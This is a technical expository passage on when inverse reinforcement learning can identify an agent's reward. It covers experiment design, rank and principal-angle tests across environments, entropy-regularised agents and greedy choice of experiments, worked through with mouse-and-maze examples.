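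Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity that arises when rewards depend on the next state. On a floor where a step right succeeds nine times in ten, adding 1 to the reward for a successful step and subtracting 9 from the reward for a slip leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the mouse behaves the same. On a dry floor, where every step succeeds, the same change raises the expected reward by 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learner has observed only one set of dynamics, then for any action whose transition probabilities change in a new environment, some reward function fits the observations perfectly and gives that action any chosen expected reward in the new environment. This ambiguity is experimental because observing the mouse on more floors reduces it, unlike the ambiguity from potentials, which remains however the floor changes.

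### If the learner could build anything

When rewards depend only on the state, the learner can identify at most the canonical form of the reward function. Amin and Singh show that a learner with full control of the transition probabilities can approximate this form to any desired accuracy in few experiments. Their algorithm assumes that the learner observes the agent's policy, and it uses only two actions.

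The learner first looks for the best state. It groups the states into pairs and cuts each pair off from the rest. In each state, one action keeps the agent there and the other moves it to the paired state. Staying in $s$ forever is worth $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$, and moving to $s'$ and staying there is worth $R(s')/(1-\gamma)$. Both values have the same factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward, whatever the discount factor. Because the pairs are separate, one experiment can compare the states in every pair at once. The learner then pairs up the winners for the next experiment and repeats this until one state is left. A second tournament, in which the losers advance, finds the worst state.

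The learner then makes the best and the worst state inescapable and offers the agent a gamble in each of the others. One action stays put. The other leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst with probability $1-p$. On the canonical scale, where the best state has reward 1 and the worst 0, the agent compares

$$\frac{R(s)}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0}{1-\gamma} = \frac{p}{1-\gamma}.$$

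The discount factor cancels again, and the agent gambles if $p$ is above $R(s)$.

If a square is worth 0.3, the mouse gambles when offered $p = 0.5$, so the learner knows the reward is at most 0.5. The mouse stays when offered 0.25, so the reward is at least 0.25. It gambles again at 0.375, which lowers the upper bound to 0.375. Each choice halves the interval that could contain the reward. The learner can set a different $p$ in every square, so a single experiment halves the intervals for all of them.

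For 100 states, each tournament takes 7 rounds (100 candidates, then 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1). Seven halvings then narrow every other reward to an interval of width 1/128, which is less than 0.01. The two tournaments and the halvings take 21 experiments in total. In general the number is about $2\log_2 d + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, or $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$, so 10,000 states need only 35. The learner can also run the two tournaments in parallel, because the first round splits the states into winners and losers. This reduces the total for 100 states from 21 to 14.

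These figures depend heavily on seeing the whole policy. If the learner saw only one path per experiment, the same design would reveal only one choice at a time, because the mouse either stays where it started or ends up in an inescapable state. Seven gambles for each of 98 squares would take 686 experiments, on top of the tournaments. Binary search also can't recover from a mistake. If the mouse with the 0.3 square mistakenly refuses the gamble at $p = 0.5$ once, the learner concludes that the reward is at least 0.5, and no later answer can bring the estimate back below that. Few real experimenters have this much control. Still, the algorithm establishes that the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, apart from units and zero point, comes from watching the agent in too few environments.

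### A known reward as a yardstick

In the setting Amin and colleagues study, the agent is a person who has the same private reward $\theta$ in every task. Task $t$ adds a reward $R_t$ that the learner knows, such as a bonus for parking the car, and the agent acts optimally for the sum $\theta + R_t$.

The known reward fixes the scale of $\theta$. Doubling $\theta$ used to make no difference, but now it gives the private reward more weight relative to the task. The paper proves that two private rewards $\theta$ and $\theta'$ lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks exactly when they differ by a constant. The argument about the zero point proves one direction. For the other, Amin and colleagues choose the task reward $R_t = -\theta'$. An agent with private reward $\theta'$ then has a total reward of 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it. An agent with private reward $\theta$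 has a total of $\theta - \theta'$. If this is not constant, it is lower in some state $i$ than in some state $j$. In an environment where the agent can either stay in $i$ or move to $j$ for good, staying is then suboptimal for this agent.

To remove the constant, the learner picks a reference state and sets its reward to 0. It can then use the same environment for every task, one in which the agent can stay in any state or move permanently to the reference state. Staying in $s$ brings $\theta(s) + R_t(s)$ per step and moving brings 0, so the agent's choice shows whether $\theta(s)$ is above or below $-R_t(s)$. By changing $R_t(s)$ from task to task, the learner conducts a binary search in all states at once. If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks leave intervals of width 1/64, whose midpoints are within 0.01 of the truth. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes $O(\log(1/\varepsilon))$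 tasks, regardless of the number of states. The learner no longer needs the tournaments because it doesn't have to measure against a best and a worst state.

The task reward $R_t$ sets the scale of the private reward $\theta$ correctly only if the agent gives $R_t$ its stated weight. An agent that gives it twice that weight maximises $\theta + 2R_t$, which is equivalent to maximising $\theta/2 + R_t$. The learner would then report half the true private reward, and nothing in the agent's behaviour would contradict it.

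### When the learner cannot choose the tasks

A household robot or a self-driving car cannot choose its tasks. In general it cannot identify $\theta$, because the same task might come up every day. Copying the first demonstration would then be enough, so Amin and colleagues count the learner's mistakes instead of requiring it to identify $\theta$. For each task the learner proposes a policy. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, the learner has made a mistake, and the agent demonstrates an optimal policy. (The agent only has to judge whether the loss exceeds $\varepsilon$, not how large it is.) For the proof, an adversary picks the tasks and may adapt them to everything the learner has done.

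The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that always contains $\theta$. The ellipsoid has $d$ dimensions, one for each state except the reference state. In each task, the learner acts as if the ellipsoid's centre $c$ were the private reward.

Let $\eta$ list the share of discounted time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and let $\eta^*$ do the same for the agent's. The value of a policy, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 in total, is then its list of shares multiplied by the rewards and added up. If the learner has made a mistake,

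$$(\theta + R_t)\cdot(\eta^* - \eta) > \varepsilon, \qquad\text{while}\qquad (c + R_t)\cdot(\eta^* - \eta) \le 0,$$

because the learner's policy was optimal for $c + R_t$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes the task reward:

$$(\theta - c)\cdot(\eta^* - \eta) > \varepsilon.$$

So the learner knows which side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre contains $\theta$. It discards the other half of the ellipsoid and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains. The new ellipsoid has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the volume of the old one, by a standard result from linear programming.

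The volume cannot shrink for ever. Any candidate $\theta'$ that the learner discards has $(\theta' - c)\cdot(\eta^* - \eta) < 0$, and hence $(\theta - \theta')\cdot(\eta^* - \eta) > \varepsilon$. The entries of $\eta^* - \eta$ add up to at most 2 in absolute value, so $\theta'$ must differ from $\theta$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in at least one state. Candidates closer than that are safe, and they fill a region at least as large as a ball of radius $\varepsilon/4$. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt d$. The number of mistakes $M$ therefore satisfies

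$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \le d \ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le 2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

which is $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$. It does not matter how long the sequence of tasks is or how many policies each environment allows.

Amin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of mistakes an adversary can force any learner to make. Suppose each private reward is drawn at random between −1 and 1. The adversary asks about one state at a time, and the learner must guess whether that state is better or worse than the reference state, given the task reward. The adversary sets the task reward so that the two answers are equally likely, so the learner is wrong about half the time. Each answer halves the interval of possible private rewards for that state. After going through all $d$ states, the adversary starts again on the halved intervals, and it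 can continue until they are about as narrow as $\varepsilon$. Any algorithm therefore makes $\Omega(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$ mistakes in expectation, meaning at least some constant multiple of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The learner asked the same questions in its own binary search, but it asked about all states in one task and did not have to guess the answers first.

The table compares the results for 100 states (so $d = 99$ in the last two rows) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In the first two rows, $\varepsilon$ is the error in the inferred reward, and in the other rows it is the loss that counts as a mistake.

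| Setting | Growth | 100 states, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner builds any environment | $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ | 21 experiments |
| Learner also sets a known task reward | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 7 tasks |
| Adversary picks tasks, ellipsoid algorithm | $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ | at most about 164,000 mistakes |
| Adversary picks tasks, any algorithm | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | at least about 124 mistakes |

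No user would tolerate 164,000 mistakes, but this is a worst-case bound, and much of it comes from using ellipsoids. With $d = 99$, each mistake is guaranteed to reduce the volume by only half a percent, because the new ellipsoid adds back most of the volume that the cut removed. A learner could instead keep the exact region that remains possible and act on its centre of gravity. By Grünbaum's theorem, any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least $1/e$ of it, or about 37 percent. The same proof then gives at most about 1,300 mistakes, and the bound grows in proportion to $d$ rather than $d^2$. However, computing the exact centre of gravity of a region in 99 dimensions takes a great deal of computation, whereas the centre of an ellipsoid is part of its description.

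Describing states by features also helps, because $d$ is then the number of features rather than the number of states. With five features, each between −1 and 1, and the same tolerance of 0.01, the ellipsoid bound is about 500 mistakes in a maze of any size.

All this assumes that the agent reveals the whole of $\eta^*$. Amin and colleagues extend the algorithm to single trajectories, where the agent steps in as soon as the learner takes an action more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. The agent demonstrates from that state, because a demonstration from the start might never reach it. Since a single trajectory may be unrepresentative, the learner averages a batch of demonstrations before each cut. The trajectories can be short (36 steps are enough for $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$), but the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, which here is 10,000.

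### One environment and many task rewards

A learner can make few mistakes without knowing $\theta$. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause the learner to make another mistake, the centre of the ellipsoid is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$ in every state. A learner that does not choose its tasks cannot ensure that it reaches this point, so they also consider a learner that can choose the task rewards but must accept one fixed environment.

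The learner sets $R_t = -c$, which cancels its current estimate. By its own lights every policy is now equally good. If the estimate is wrong, some policies are in fact better than others, and choosing a bad one leads to a demonstration and another cut. The learner does not know which policies are bad, so the theorem promises only that a suitable sequence of task rewards and tie-breaks exists. Its length is $O(d^2\log(d/\varepsilon))$, and at the end the error in each state is at most

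$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}},$$

where $K$ is the number of policies. The *spread* measures how much the lists of time shares differ from one policy to another in the direction where they differ least. (Technically, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix of these lists after subtracting their average.) $K$ can be astronomically large, but the result also holds for any selection of policies, so a few very different ones may give a better bound than all of them.

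Suppose the mouse starts on a square with reward 0, where it can stay or move permanently to x or y. Under each of the three policies, the mouse spends all its time in one square, so the spread is 0.58 and the error is at most $1.7\varepsilon$. If the way to y is so slippery that a mouse that keeps trying to reach it spends only a tenth of its discounted time there, the spread falls to 0.07 and the bound on the error rises to $14\varepsilon$. If the mouse cannot reach y at all, the spread is 0 and the bound is infinite. Whatever task reward the learner then offers for y, the mouse's behaviour will show nothing about what y is worth to it.

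## When does a limited set of environments hold enough information?

An experiment never enlarges the consistent set, so when the universe is limited, running every environment in it gives the learner the smallest consistent set it can reach.

Suppose the laboratory has room to make the arm to x at most 10 steps longer than the arm to y, so that $k$ in the two-arm maze runs from 0 to 10. A mouse with rewards of 1 for x and 0.1 for y goes to x in all eleven mazes, because even ten extra steps leave x with $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.107, of its value. The learner finds out only that the ratio $y/x$ lies between 0 and 0.107, so it cannot rule out that y is worthless to the mouse. At $k = 11$ the tested ratio would be 0.086, and the mouse would go to y, which would show the learner that y has some value.

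The maze with $k = 10$ would have given the same result on its own. How much the learner can find out from the eleven mazes also depends on the mouse's preferences. If the ratio is 0.5, the learner can narrow it to between 0.41 and 0.512, but if the mouse prefers y to x, the learner can tell only that the ratio is at least 1. So when an agent always takes the best action, whether a limited set of environments holds enough information depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find. For a certain kind of noisy agent, it depends only on the environments, and the learner can work it out before the first experiment.

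### Reading rewards off choice probabilities

An *entropy-regularised* agent collects a bonus for keeping its choices random. In each state it receives, on top of its reward, $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice, which is 0 if it always does the same thing and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The number $\lambda$ is the temperature. In this part of the literature the reward $r(s,a)$ may depend on the action as well as the state. The best policy for such an agent is

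$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')V(s') - V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $V(s)$ is the best total the agent can expect from $s$, bonuses included. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists arrive at the same formula from a different story, in which people always choose what is best for them but respond to things the researcher cannot see.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

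$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')V(s').$$

A learner that has watched for long enough knows $\pi$. If it also knows $\lambda$ and the dynamics, $V$ is the only unknown in the formula for $r$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the observations do not constrain $V$. For any choice of numbers $v(s)$, one for each state, the formula gives a reward $r$. Putting this $r$ and $v$ back into the formula for the policy returns the observed probabilities. Because these add up to 1 in every state, $v$ is the correct value function for $r$, so the observed policy is optimal for $r$.

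One environment therefore leaves one free number per state. A maze with 100 squares and five actions has 500 unknown rewards. The five action probabilities in each square add up to 1, so only four are independent. That gives 400 independent numbers and leaves 100 free.

This freedom has the form of potential shaping. If the reward could depend on where the agent ends up, no change of dynamics could expose it. Here a change of dynamics can, because $r(s,a)$ isn't allowed to depend on that. A change to the reward that doesn't affect behaviour on a dry floor would have to be different on a slippery one, but the agent has the same reward on both. This restriction also means that the results below don't cover a mouse that enjoys *getting* to square 4. On a floor where a step succeeds nine times in ten, that mouse expects nine tenths of the pleasure from a step to the right, so its $r(s,a)$ varies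 with the floor.

### Two mice that behave alike

Suppose a cage has two squares and two levers. The "stay" lever always keeps a mouse in its current square, and the "switch" lever always moves it to the other. Let $\gamma = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1$. One mouse receives a reward of 1 for every step it begins in square 2, whichever lever it presses. Square 2 is then worth 1 more to it than square 1, or 0.8 after discounting, so in square 1 it presses "switch" with probability $e^{0.8}/(1+e^{0.8}) \approx 0.69$. In square 2 it presses "stay" with the same probability.

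Another mouse is rewarded for pressing certain levers, regardless of where it ends up. It earns 0.8 for pressing "switch" in square 1 or "stay" in square 2, and nothing for the other two combinations. It also presses the rewarded lever in each square with probability 0.69, so no number of observations in this cage will distinguish it from the mouse that likes square 2.

If the learner gives both squares the same $v$, it infers that the mouse loves the lever. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly make this choice, which amounts to assuming that the agent never looks ahead.

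### A test for two environments

Now let the learner watch the agent in two environments with dynamics $P^1$ and $P^2$. The formula for the reward holds in both, with a separate unknown value function in each. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every action $a$,

$$(I - \gamma P^1_a)\,v_1 - (I - \gamma P^2_a)\,v_2 = \lambda\log\pi_2(a|\cdot) - \lambda\log\pi_1(a|\cdot).$$

The right side is known. The true value functions solve these equations, and any other solution differs from them by a pair that solves

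$$(I - \gamma P^1_a)\,v_1 = (I - \gamma P^2_a)\,v_2 \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

Giving every state the same number $c$ in both environments is always a solution, because each row of $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ sums to 1. This adds $(1-\gamma)c$ to every reward. If all solutions have this form, the learner can determine the reward up to a constant. Any other solution changes the rewards by unequal amounts without changing the behaviour in either environment.

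Cao and colleagues state this condition and call a pair of environments that satisfies it "value-distinguishing". (An equation in their proof repeats the first value function where the second belongs, but the definition and the theorem are right.) Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that a computer can check. They put $I - \gamma P^1_a$ and $I - \gamma P^2_a$ side by side, stack the results for all actions, and compute the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. With $d$ states, the matrix has $2d$ columns. The constants always reduce the rank by one, so the reward is identifiable exactly when the rank is $2d - 1$. For 100 squares and five actions, the matrix has 500 rows and 200 columns, and its rank must be 199. Rolland and colleagues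 prove that their condition is equivalent to Cao's and extend it to three or more environments.

Neither the policies nor the rewards appear in the matrix, which is why the learner can apply the test in advance.

Suppose the learner builds another cage in which "switch" works only half the time. The "stay" lever does the same in both cages, so its equations read $(1-\gamma)v_1 = (1-\gamma)v_2$, and the two value functions must be equal. Call them both $v$. For "switch" in square 1, the equation then reduces to

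$$v(2) = \tfrac12 v(1) + \tfrac12 v(2),$$

so $v(1) = v(2)$. Only constants remain, and the pair passes. In the cage with the faulty lever, the mouse that likes square 2 presses "switch" in square 1 with probability 0.66, because the lever has become less useful to it. The mouse that likes levers still presses it with probability 0.69.

### A square that no experiment touches

Now add a square 3 and a third lever, "door", which moves the mouse between squares 1 and 3 and does nothing in square 2. The "switch" lever does nothing in square 3. If the two cages still differ only in how well "switch" works, the equations again give $v_1 = v_2 = v$ and $v(1) = v(2)$, but $v(3)$ can be anything. The rank is 4 instead of the required 5.

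Raising $v(3)$ by 1 changes the reward in a way the learner cannot detect. It adds 0.2 to the reward for each step the mouse stays in square 3, adds 1 to the reward for leaving, and subtracts 0.8 from the reward for entering. The learner therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that dislikes entering square 3 but likes being there from one that is indifferent to both. This ambiguity remains because the chances of entering square 3 are the same in both cages, so changing where the mouse goes when it leaves would not help.

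A cage in which "door" works half the time and "switch" always works would supply the missing comparison. Observations from this cage and the ordinary one together show that $v(1) = v(3)$ but leave $v(2)$ undetermined, so that pair fails too. Only the pair of altered cages passes. A learner that can observe only two cages should therefore skip the ordinary one, a choice that would be hard to guess without computing the ranks.

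Such failures are rare if the dynamics vary in every respect. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. Two grids of 100 squares that differed only in how often the agent slipped also met the rank condition.

Some universes don't hold enough information to identify the reward, however many environments they contain. For example, the cage might contain a lamp that goes on and off by itself, so that the state consists of the mouse's square and whether the lamp is on. The learner can change the lamp's timing between experiments, but the mouse can't affect it. If the mouse enjoys the light, it enjoys it equally whatever it does, so its behaviour never reveals this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that a state variable that depends only on its own past makes the reward unidentifiable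 from any number of agents. Such variables, including the weather and the stock market, are common in economic data.

### Passing the test by a narrow margin

A rank is a whole number, so the test cannot show when a set of environments only just passes. The learner can distinguish choice probabilities of 0.66 and 0.69 with a million observations but not with fifty. The difference reaches two standard errors after about a thousand choices.

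*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of two environments that pass the rank test but can still badly mislead a learner. The agent prefers one of two states. Its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. The negative of the true reward explains the agent's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, so a learner with finite data may well settle on it. In a new environment where actions do have an effect, a machine with this reward would seek out the wrong state.

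Their remedy is to measure how different two environments are. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behaviour unaltered form a subspace with one dimension per state, like a line or a plane through the origin. A change that lies in both subspaces can't be detected in either environment. *Principal angles* extend the angle between two lines to these subspaces. The smallest is always 0, because the constant shifts lie in both subspaces. The next one, $\theta_2$, measures how close the two subspaces come to each other in the remaining directions. If $\theta_2$ is 0, they share another direction and the rank test fails. If it is small but not 0, some change to the reward has no effect in one environment and almost none in the other.

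Finite data confine the learned reward to a band around each subspace (shifted so that it passes through the true reward). The learned reward can be anywhere the two bands overlap, which is a small square if they cross at a right angle and a long, thin diamond if they cross at a narrow angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour formalize this by proving that if the agent's behaviour in both environments is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal for the learned reward, then acting on that reward in *any* environment loses at most a constant times $\hat\varepsilon/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$.

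The table applies this to the ordinary two-square cage, paired with various other cages. Its middle columns give the probability that each mouse presses "switch" in square 1 of the other cage.

| Other cage | Mouse that likes square 2 | Mouse that likes levers | $\theta_2$ | $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "switch" works 9 times in 10 | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.6° | 35,000 |
| "switch" works half the time | 0.661 | 0.690 | 5.0° | 530 |
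| "switch" works 1 time in 10 | 0.571 | 0.690 | 22.7° | 26 |
| "switch" never works | 0.500 | 0.690 | 38.7° | 9 |
| the levers exchange their functions | 0.310 | 0.690 | 77.3° | 2.6 |

All five pairs pass the rank test. A cage where neither lever moves the mouse is more informative than one where "switch" works half the time, because any preference between levers that don't move the mouse must be for the lever itself.

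The angle is more useful for comparing environments than as a guarantee. For this cage, with rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in front of the last column exceeds a billion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large and hold for the worst case. They also extend the theorem to more than two environments by using the pair with the largest angle. They expect this bound to be loose, since several environments together may provide information that no pair does.

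In their simulations, two agents crossed a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds increased the angle between the two environments. As the angle grew, the learned rewards came closer to the true reward and worked better in a south wind and on a grid with relabelled actions. The smallest data set contained 1,000 demonstrations from each agent, far more than the handful a human would provide.

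Villin and colleagues used principal angles to construct the random environments for their first experiment. They adjusted the dynamics until the closest and farthest pairs of environments both approached a target angle. They could also add a term that set some environments further apart from the rest than others.

### Acting well without knowing the reward

A learner can act well in a particular new environment without knowing the full reward function, as long as every reward function that is still possible has the same optimal policy there.

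Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for this. Adding the new environment to the matrix adds $d$ unknowns, which make up its value function. If the rank also rises by exactly $d$, the new equations only determine the new unknowns. The learner would then learn nothing more about the reward by watching the agent there, so any reward that fits the old environments gives the right policy in the new one. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits everything observed so far leads to a worse policy.

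In the three-square example, observing the agent in the ordinary cage and the one with the faulty "switch" did not determine the reward around square 3. The learner can still act optimally in a cage where "switch" works one time in ten, because the chances of entering square 3 haven't changed. It isn't guaranteed to do so if the door sticks, because that changes those chances. Similarly, a machine with a mistaken reward for lamplight behaves correctly until someone gives it a lamp switch.

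Rolland and colleagues studied a grid with random winds that the agent cannot influence. They found that observing agents under additional wind distributions helped up to the fourth, but not beyond it. The reward was still not identifiable, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under winds that none of the agents had faced. They conjecture that the improvement stopped at four distributions because the wind could blow in four directions.

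Similarity between environments thus makes a reward harder to learn but easier to transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned in a single environment works well in another if even the *largest* principal angle between them is small. The two mice behave almost identically to each other in both the ordinary cage and the one where "switch" works nine times in ten, so this pair of cages is poor for telling them apart. For the same reason, a machine that has mistaken one mouse for the other will do little harm by moving between those cages.

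### Assumptions in place of environments

If the universe lacks the right environment, the learner can assume something about the reward instead. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state is often enough. The reward then cancels when the learner compares two actions in the same state:

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)} = \gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P_a(s,s') - P_b(s,s')\bigr]V(s').$$

In the ordinary cage this shows at once that square 2 is worth 1 more than square 1, and it rules out the mouse that likes levers. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when these comparisons connect all the states. They don't connect them on a ring of six squares where the mouse must step left or right every time. The mouse alternates between odd and even squares, so no choice compares an odd square with an even one.

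A deadline can also provide the information that another environment would. An agent with few steps left cares less about the distant future, so its behaviour changes as time runs out, even if its reward stays the same. Cao and colleagues study deterministic environments in which the agent can stay where it starts. They prove that if the agent can reach every state in at most $n$ steps, a horizon of $n + 1$ steps is enough to identify a fixed reward up to a constant. So four steps are enough for a mouse that starts in square 1 of the four-square corridor. The learner must know the agent's choice probabilities at every step and the reward for the final state.

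If the reward changes over time, there is one unknown per state per step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) proposes two ways to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. The first is to prefer the reward that changes least often. The algorithm starts at the last step, extends a stretch of constant reward as far back as the behaviour allows, and then begins a new stretch. The paper proves that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. The second is to prefer the reward that needs the fewest features. This number is the rank of a matrix whose columns list the rewards at each time step, and standard methods can approximately minimise it. Both methods apply Occam's razor, so if an agent's reward changed more often than its behaviour required, the first method would infer a reward simpler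 than the true one, and the data would not reveal the error.

A limited set of environments is more likely to be enough when the learner knows the reward's features beforehand. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently. With 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, but 799 was necessary. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the same two environments determined the three weights exactly. No constant was left undetermined, because no combination of these three quantities is the same in every state.

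Economists often fix the reward for one action, such as doing nothing, and measure the other rewards relative to it. This "anchor" supplies one number per state, which is what observing a single environment leaves undetermined. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume such an anchor and study how errors in the learned reward affect decisions in a new environment. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it carries any error from the first step into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of imperfectly fitted values in the old environment but not the effect of errors in the estimated dynamics. Their bound on the loss from acting on the result shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as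 much data from both environments.

They tested both procedures on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight combinations of treatments, using "no treatment" as the anchor. With 2,500 episodes from the old environment, the joint method reduced the squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from the resulting treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

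More data cannot correct a wrong anchor. Suppose the learner watches the mouse that likes square 2 in the ordinary cage and assumes that pressing "stay" is worth 0 everywhere. The formula then gives a reward of 4 for pressing "switch" in square 1 and −4 in square 2. This reward reproduces the mouse's behaviour exactly. But if the levers swap functions, a machine with this reward stays in square 1 and presses "switch" almost without pause, while the mouse would try to leave.

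### Better estimates from the same environment

All these tests require the learner to know the dynamics. If it has only estimates, tiny errors can raise the computed rank and turn a failure into a pass. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin, based on how far the estimated matrix is from losing another dimension of rank. For the ordinary cage and the one where "switch" works half the time, the learner must know the success rate to within about 2.4 percentage points, if the error is the same in both squares. This margin is cautious, because the pair would pass at any success rate below 1.

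*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is about a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor the agent's policy. The learner chooses which parts of a single environment to explore so that it can estimate the consistent set with as few samples as possible. More samples from that environment make the estimate more accurate, but they don't make the consistent set itself smaller.

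## How should a small budget of experiments be spent?

A learner can rarely observe the agent in every environment in its universe. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 places for an inner wall, so there are $2^{180}$ possible mazes, but few mice will run more than a few dozen. Amin and Singh ask which environments a learner should pick from a restricted universe if it can observe the agent in only $B$ of them.

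### Measuring what an experiment removes

To compare environments, the learner needs a number for how much it still doesn't know. Amin and Singh use the volume of the consistent set. More generally, the learner may weight reward functions by a distribution $\mu$, and then the "volume" is the probability that a reward drawn from $\mu$ fits everything observed so far:

$$\mathrm{Vol}_\mu(K(\mathcal{E})) = \Pr_{R\sim\mu}\bigl[R \in K(\mathcal{E})\bigr].$$

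If $\mu$ is uniform over the box of permitted rewards, the volume is the share of the box that is left. If some rewards are more plausible than others, $\mu$ can be the learner's prior. If each square either holds food or doesn't, $\mu$ can put equal weight on each corner of the box and none elsewhere, which makes the volume proportional to the number of food layouts that still fit the observations.

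The learner wants to make the volume small, or equivalently to make

$$f(\mathcal{E}) = V - \mathrm{Vol}_\mu(K(\mathcal{E}))$$

large, where $V$ is the volume before the first experiment. In the two-arm maze, $V$ is the area of the unit square, which is 1, and $f$ is the area that the experiments have removed from it. (A small volume does not guarantee a small error in every reward, which is a weakness of this measure.)

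### The greedy rule

The learner can't know what an experiment will remove until it has seen the agent's behaviour. Amin and Singh's rule is to assume the least helpful behaviour and choose the environment that removes most even then:

$$E_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{E\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;\min_{R\,\in\,K(\mathcal{E})}\;\min_{\pi\text{ optimal for }R\text{ in }E}\bigl[f(\mathcal{E}\cup\{(E,\pi)\}) - f(\mathcal{E})\bigr].$$

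The bracket is the volume that policy $\pi$ would remove if the agent showed it in environment $E$. The two minimums run over every policy the agent could still show, given what the learner has seen, and the maximum runs over the universe $\mathcal{U}$. If the learner sees only paths, it takes the minimum over possible paths instead. The rule is greedy because the learner plans only one experiment ahead, regardless of how much of the budget is left.

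Suppose $k$ can range from 0 to 10 in the two-arm maze, and the mouse has a reward of 1 for x and 0.1 for y. At $k = 0$, the mouse's two possible choices split the unit square into halves, so the trial removes an area of 0.5 either way. At $k = 1$, the trial would remove 0.6 if the mouse went to x, but only 0.4 if it went to y. The greedy rule therefore starts with $k = 0$. The mouse goes to x, so the ratio $y/x$ must lie between 0 and 1. The best remaining split is at $k = 3$, which tests whether the ratio is above or below 0.512.

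| Round | Maze chosen, $k$ | Least area it could remove | Mouse goes to | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | x | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.244 | x | 0.256 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.125 | x | 0.131 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.064 | x | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.013 | x | 0.054 |

Each of the first four rounds roughly halves the area. In the fifth, the learner can learn something new only from $k = 10$, and after that no informative experiments are left.

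A learner that tried the arms from longest to shortest would have finished after one experiment instead of five. Even choosing mazes at random would have left less area, on average, after each of the first three rounds, because every long arm is a good test for a mouse that cares little for y. But the learner doesn't know in advance which mouse it has. The next table gives the area left after three experiments for this mouse and for one that likes y nearly as much as x.

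| Order of the mazes | Ratio $y/x = 0.1$ | Ratio $y/x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.131 | 0.100 |
| Shortest extra arm first (0, 1, 2) | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| Longest extra arm first (10, 9, 8) | 0.054 | 0.916 |
| Random, on average | 0.093 | 0.587 |

Each fixed order works very well for one mouse and badly for another. When the greedy learner sees the second mouse go to y at $k = 3$, it goes back to $k = 1$. A learner following the second-to-last order in the table would still be trying arms that this mouse never finds worth the walk.

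An experiment with more possible outcomes can remove more of the volume. A choice between two arms removes at most half of it in the worst case. The eleven-square corridor, where the learner sees the whole policy, has ten possible outcomes, one for each place where the mouse might switch direction. The least informative outcome leaves an area of 0.18, so a single experiment in the corridor removes at least 0.82. *Worst-Case Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) also found, in tests where a learner pays for labels, that questions with more possible answers usually removed more, so the learner needed fewer questions.

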